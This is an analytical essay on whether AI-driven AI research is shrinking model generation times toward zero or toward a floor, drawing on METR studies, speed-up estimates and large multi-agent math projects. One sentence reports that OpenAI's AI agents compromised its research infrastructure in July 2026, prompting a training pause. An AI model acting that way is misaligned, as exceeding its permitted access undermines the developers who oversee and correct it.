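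No company publishes its generation time, so outsiders have to estimate it from the dates of finished models. The OpenAI dates below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and the update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The Anthropic dates are for three unreleased models that METR described and The Indian Express listed in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

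| Model | Date | Months since the one before |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenAI, release* | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 21 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1 |
| *Anthropic, end of training* | | |
| Model 2 | July 2026 | – |
| Model 3 | August–September 2026 | 1 to 2 |
| Model 4 | September–October 2026 | about 1 |

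The gaps seem to be shrinking fast, but they depend on which models one counts. If one leaves out o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's gaps are 21, 8 and 4 months, which looks a lot like Yudkowsky's series. But the 21-month gap disappears if one counts GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Modis had the same problem choosing which milestones to count.

Generation time, which also differs from the gap between models, runs from the day a model starts doing research to the day its improved successor does. A company can release models more often without shortening that time, because work on several models can overlap. Anthropic finished its three models within about four months, but work on Model 4 may have started long before Model 2 could help with it.

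Some of the delays inside the interval come from testing. When METR tests a model, the roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because the test software breaks and several people have to check suspicious results by hand. If every generation had to wait ten days for a check like this, there could be no more than 36 generations a year.

Companies can also stop the loop deliberately. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused a major stage of training on the models it planned to release next for two weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for a restriction on its Astra models that August. The computing power used for training experiments on Astra fell by 59% in a week, but experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. So a safety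 rule for one model can delay that model's successor while the laboratory's other work continues.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most thorough measurement is METR's study of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff members. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. They compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

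Other measurements are cruder. Anthropic's staff estimated their productivity in informal Slack polls, and the company counted the lines of code a typical engineer added each day. OpenAI added up the hours its agents ran. METR (2026) surveyed people on how much AI had changed the value of their work.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic: growth of the capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
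| METR on Anthropic: overall judgement of the pace | about 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| METR's survey: value of respondents' work | 1.3 times in March 2025, 2 times in March 2026 |
| OpenAI: agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 in August 2026 |
| Anthropic: code per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level |
| Anthropic's staff: own productivity | about 12 times |

The larger numbers mostly measure parts of the job. Anthropic says its figure for code almost certainly overstates productivity. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster in proportion. Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be right. If AI made half of the work twelve times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go 1.85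 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 2.

METR's own figure has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Some of the difference may not come from AI. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. However, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

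I find a speed-up of somewhat less than two the most reasonable reading.

 

A single speed-up, whatever its size, doesn't show whether another will follow. Suppose progress in the year from October 2025 was $m$ times as fast as before, and that the pace multiplies by $m$ again each time the same amount of progress is made. The next such amount then takes $1/m$ years, the one after that takes $1/m^2$, and the infinite series ends $1/(m-1)$ years after October 2026. It ends in October 2027 with METR's central figure of 2, in early 2030 with 1.3, and in April 2027 with 3, but it never ends if the pace stays at its new level.

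In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. He also quotes METR's finding that no significant bottleneck seemed likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

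People still do the parts of the work that are hardest to check. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, from November, reports that agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 35% of those that involved launching one. In the September figures, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

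### Exponential or faster

METR's time horizon is a doubtful measure of intelligence, but it has a long record. From 2019 to early 2025, it doubled about every seven months. For models from 2024 and 2025, it doubled about every three and a half months.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's evidence in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the new doubling time is 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

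These figures allow a rough test of whether the predicted date recedes. By the rule for a hyperbola with $r=2$, a doubling time of 3.5 or 3.6 months puts the singularity about five months ahead. A forecaster using this rule would have predicted the middle of 2026 at the start of 2026, and the spring of 2027 in November. The predicted date moved back about as fast as time passed, as it does on an exponential. The record looks like one exponential followed by a steeper one rather than a hyperbola.

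METR compared the two shapes directly, and an exponential fitted much better. But that comparison used models up to March 2025, so it leaves out the period when Anthropic's research sped up.

The recent measurements are also noisy. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there was little to show where its ability ended. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration around that time might be a statistical artifact. The human times were also partly guesses, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks. The November update added longer tasks, but changing the set of tasks can itself change the slope.

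Anthropic's index gives a different result from the task lengths. Exponential progress appears as a straight line on this kind of measure, so a line that becomes 1.9 times as steep means growth faster than exponential, at least for a while. The two results may be compatible, because the index includes models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi notes that with public models alone, one can argue for one jump and otherwise no change of pace. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

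Naam objects to the tasks used in the benchmarks. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the benchmarks give task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. If agents improved as fast on real work as on the benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Naam finds that they improve more slowly on real work, so the gap is widening.

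Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are skilled but new to each problem, while an expert who knows the code may need far less time. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Still, the internal figures are more relevant because the loop depends on real research.

Models still show weak judgement in METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

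### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The most striking examples of a lot of work being done in little calendar time came from mathematics in 2026. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that a singularity, where the flow reaches infinite speed, can occur under a smooth outside force.

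The other two projects turned existing human proofs into a form a computer can check. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents spent 24 days doing the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is about 15,000 pages long. The table assumes that "dozens" means 50 and that every agent worked throughout.

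| Project | Agents | Calendar time | Total agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 | 88 hours | 100 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 50 | 11 days | 1.5 years |
| Finite simple groups | 50 | 24 days | 3.3 years |

Together, the agents did a century of agent-time work in less than four days, but each worked for at most 88 hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times as fast as people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. If the agents here thought five times as fast as a person, the project lasted at most about 18 subjective days for each of them. One agent would have to run about 10,000 times as fast as these did to do that century of work alone in 88 hours.

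In these projects, the longest chain of steps that each depended on the one before can't have taken more than 88 hours at the agents' pace. Nobody could be sure beforehand that a famous problem would divide so well into parallel work. Formal proofs divide well because, once people have broken a proof into lemmas, different agents can work on different lemmas and a computer can check each one immediately. METR also distinguishes between total work and sequential work when it measures task length, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task.

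The agent time does not measure all of the thinking either. Many of the 10,000 agents may have followed dead ends, and the two formal proofs started from decades of human work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work, though OpenAI denies having seen it. If he is right, some of the slowest steps came before the 88 hours began.

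OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday also measures parallel work, which can shorten a generation of AI development only to the time taken by its longest chain of steps that must be done in order.

### What would show a floor

A few loops would not be enough to tell whether generation times are shrinking toward zero or toward a floor. Loops of 6, 3 and 1.5 months would suggest that all the remaining loops fit into another month and a half. But loops of 6, 4 and 3 months could be approaching either zero or a floor of two months. The fourth and fifth loops would make it easier to tell.

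Generation times would probably be shrinking towards zero if every stage, including the final tests and human decisions, got shorter in proportion. Companies would also find that small, quick experiments predicted the results of full training runs more and more reliably. Capability would rise faster each year even if each generation improved no more than the last.

If the intervals had a floor, they would stop shrinking even as the agents kept improving. Researchers would spend more of their time waiting for chips, training runs or approval. OpenAI expects that computing power may become this kind of bottleneck as others ease. After bending upwards, Anthropic's index would settle into a new straight line, steeper than the old one.

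OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If agents then choose the research questions and judge the answers, but developing a successor model still takes months, human judgement did not set the minimum development time.
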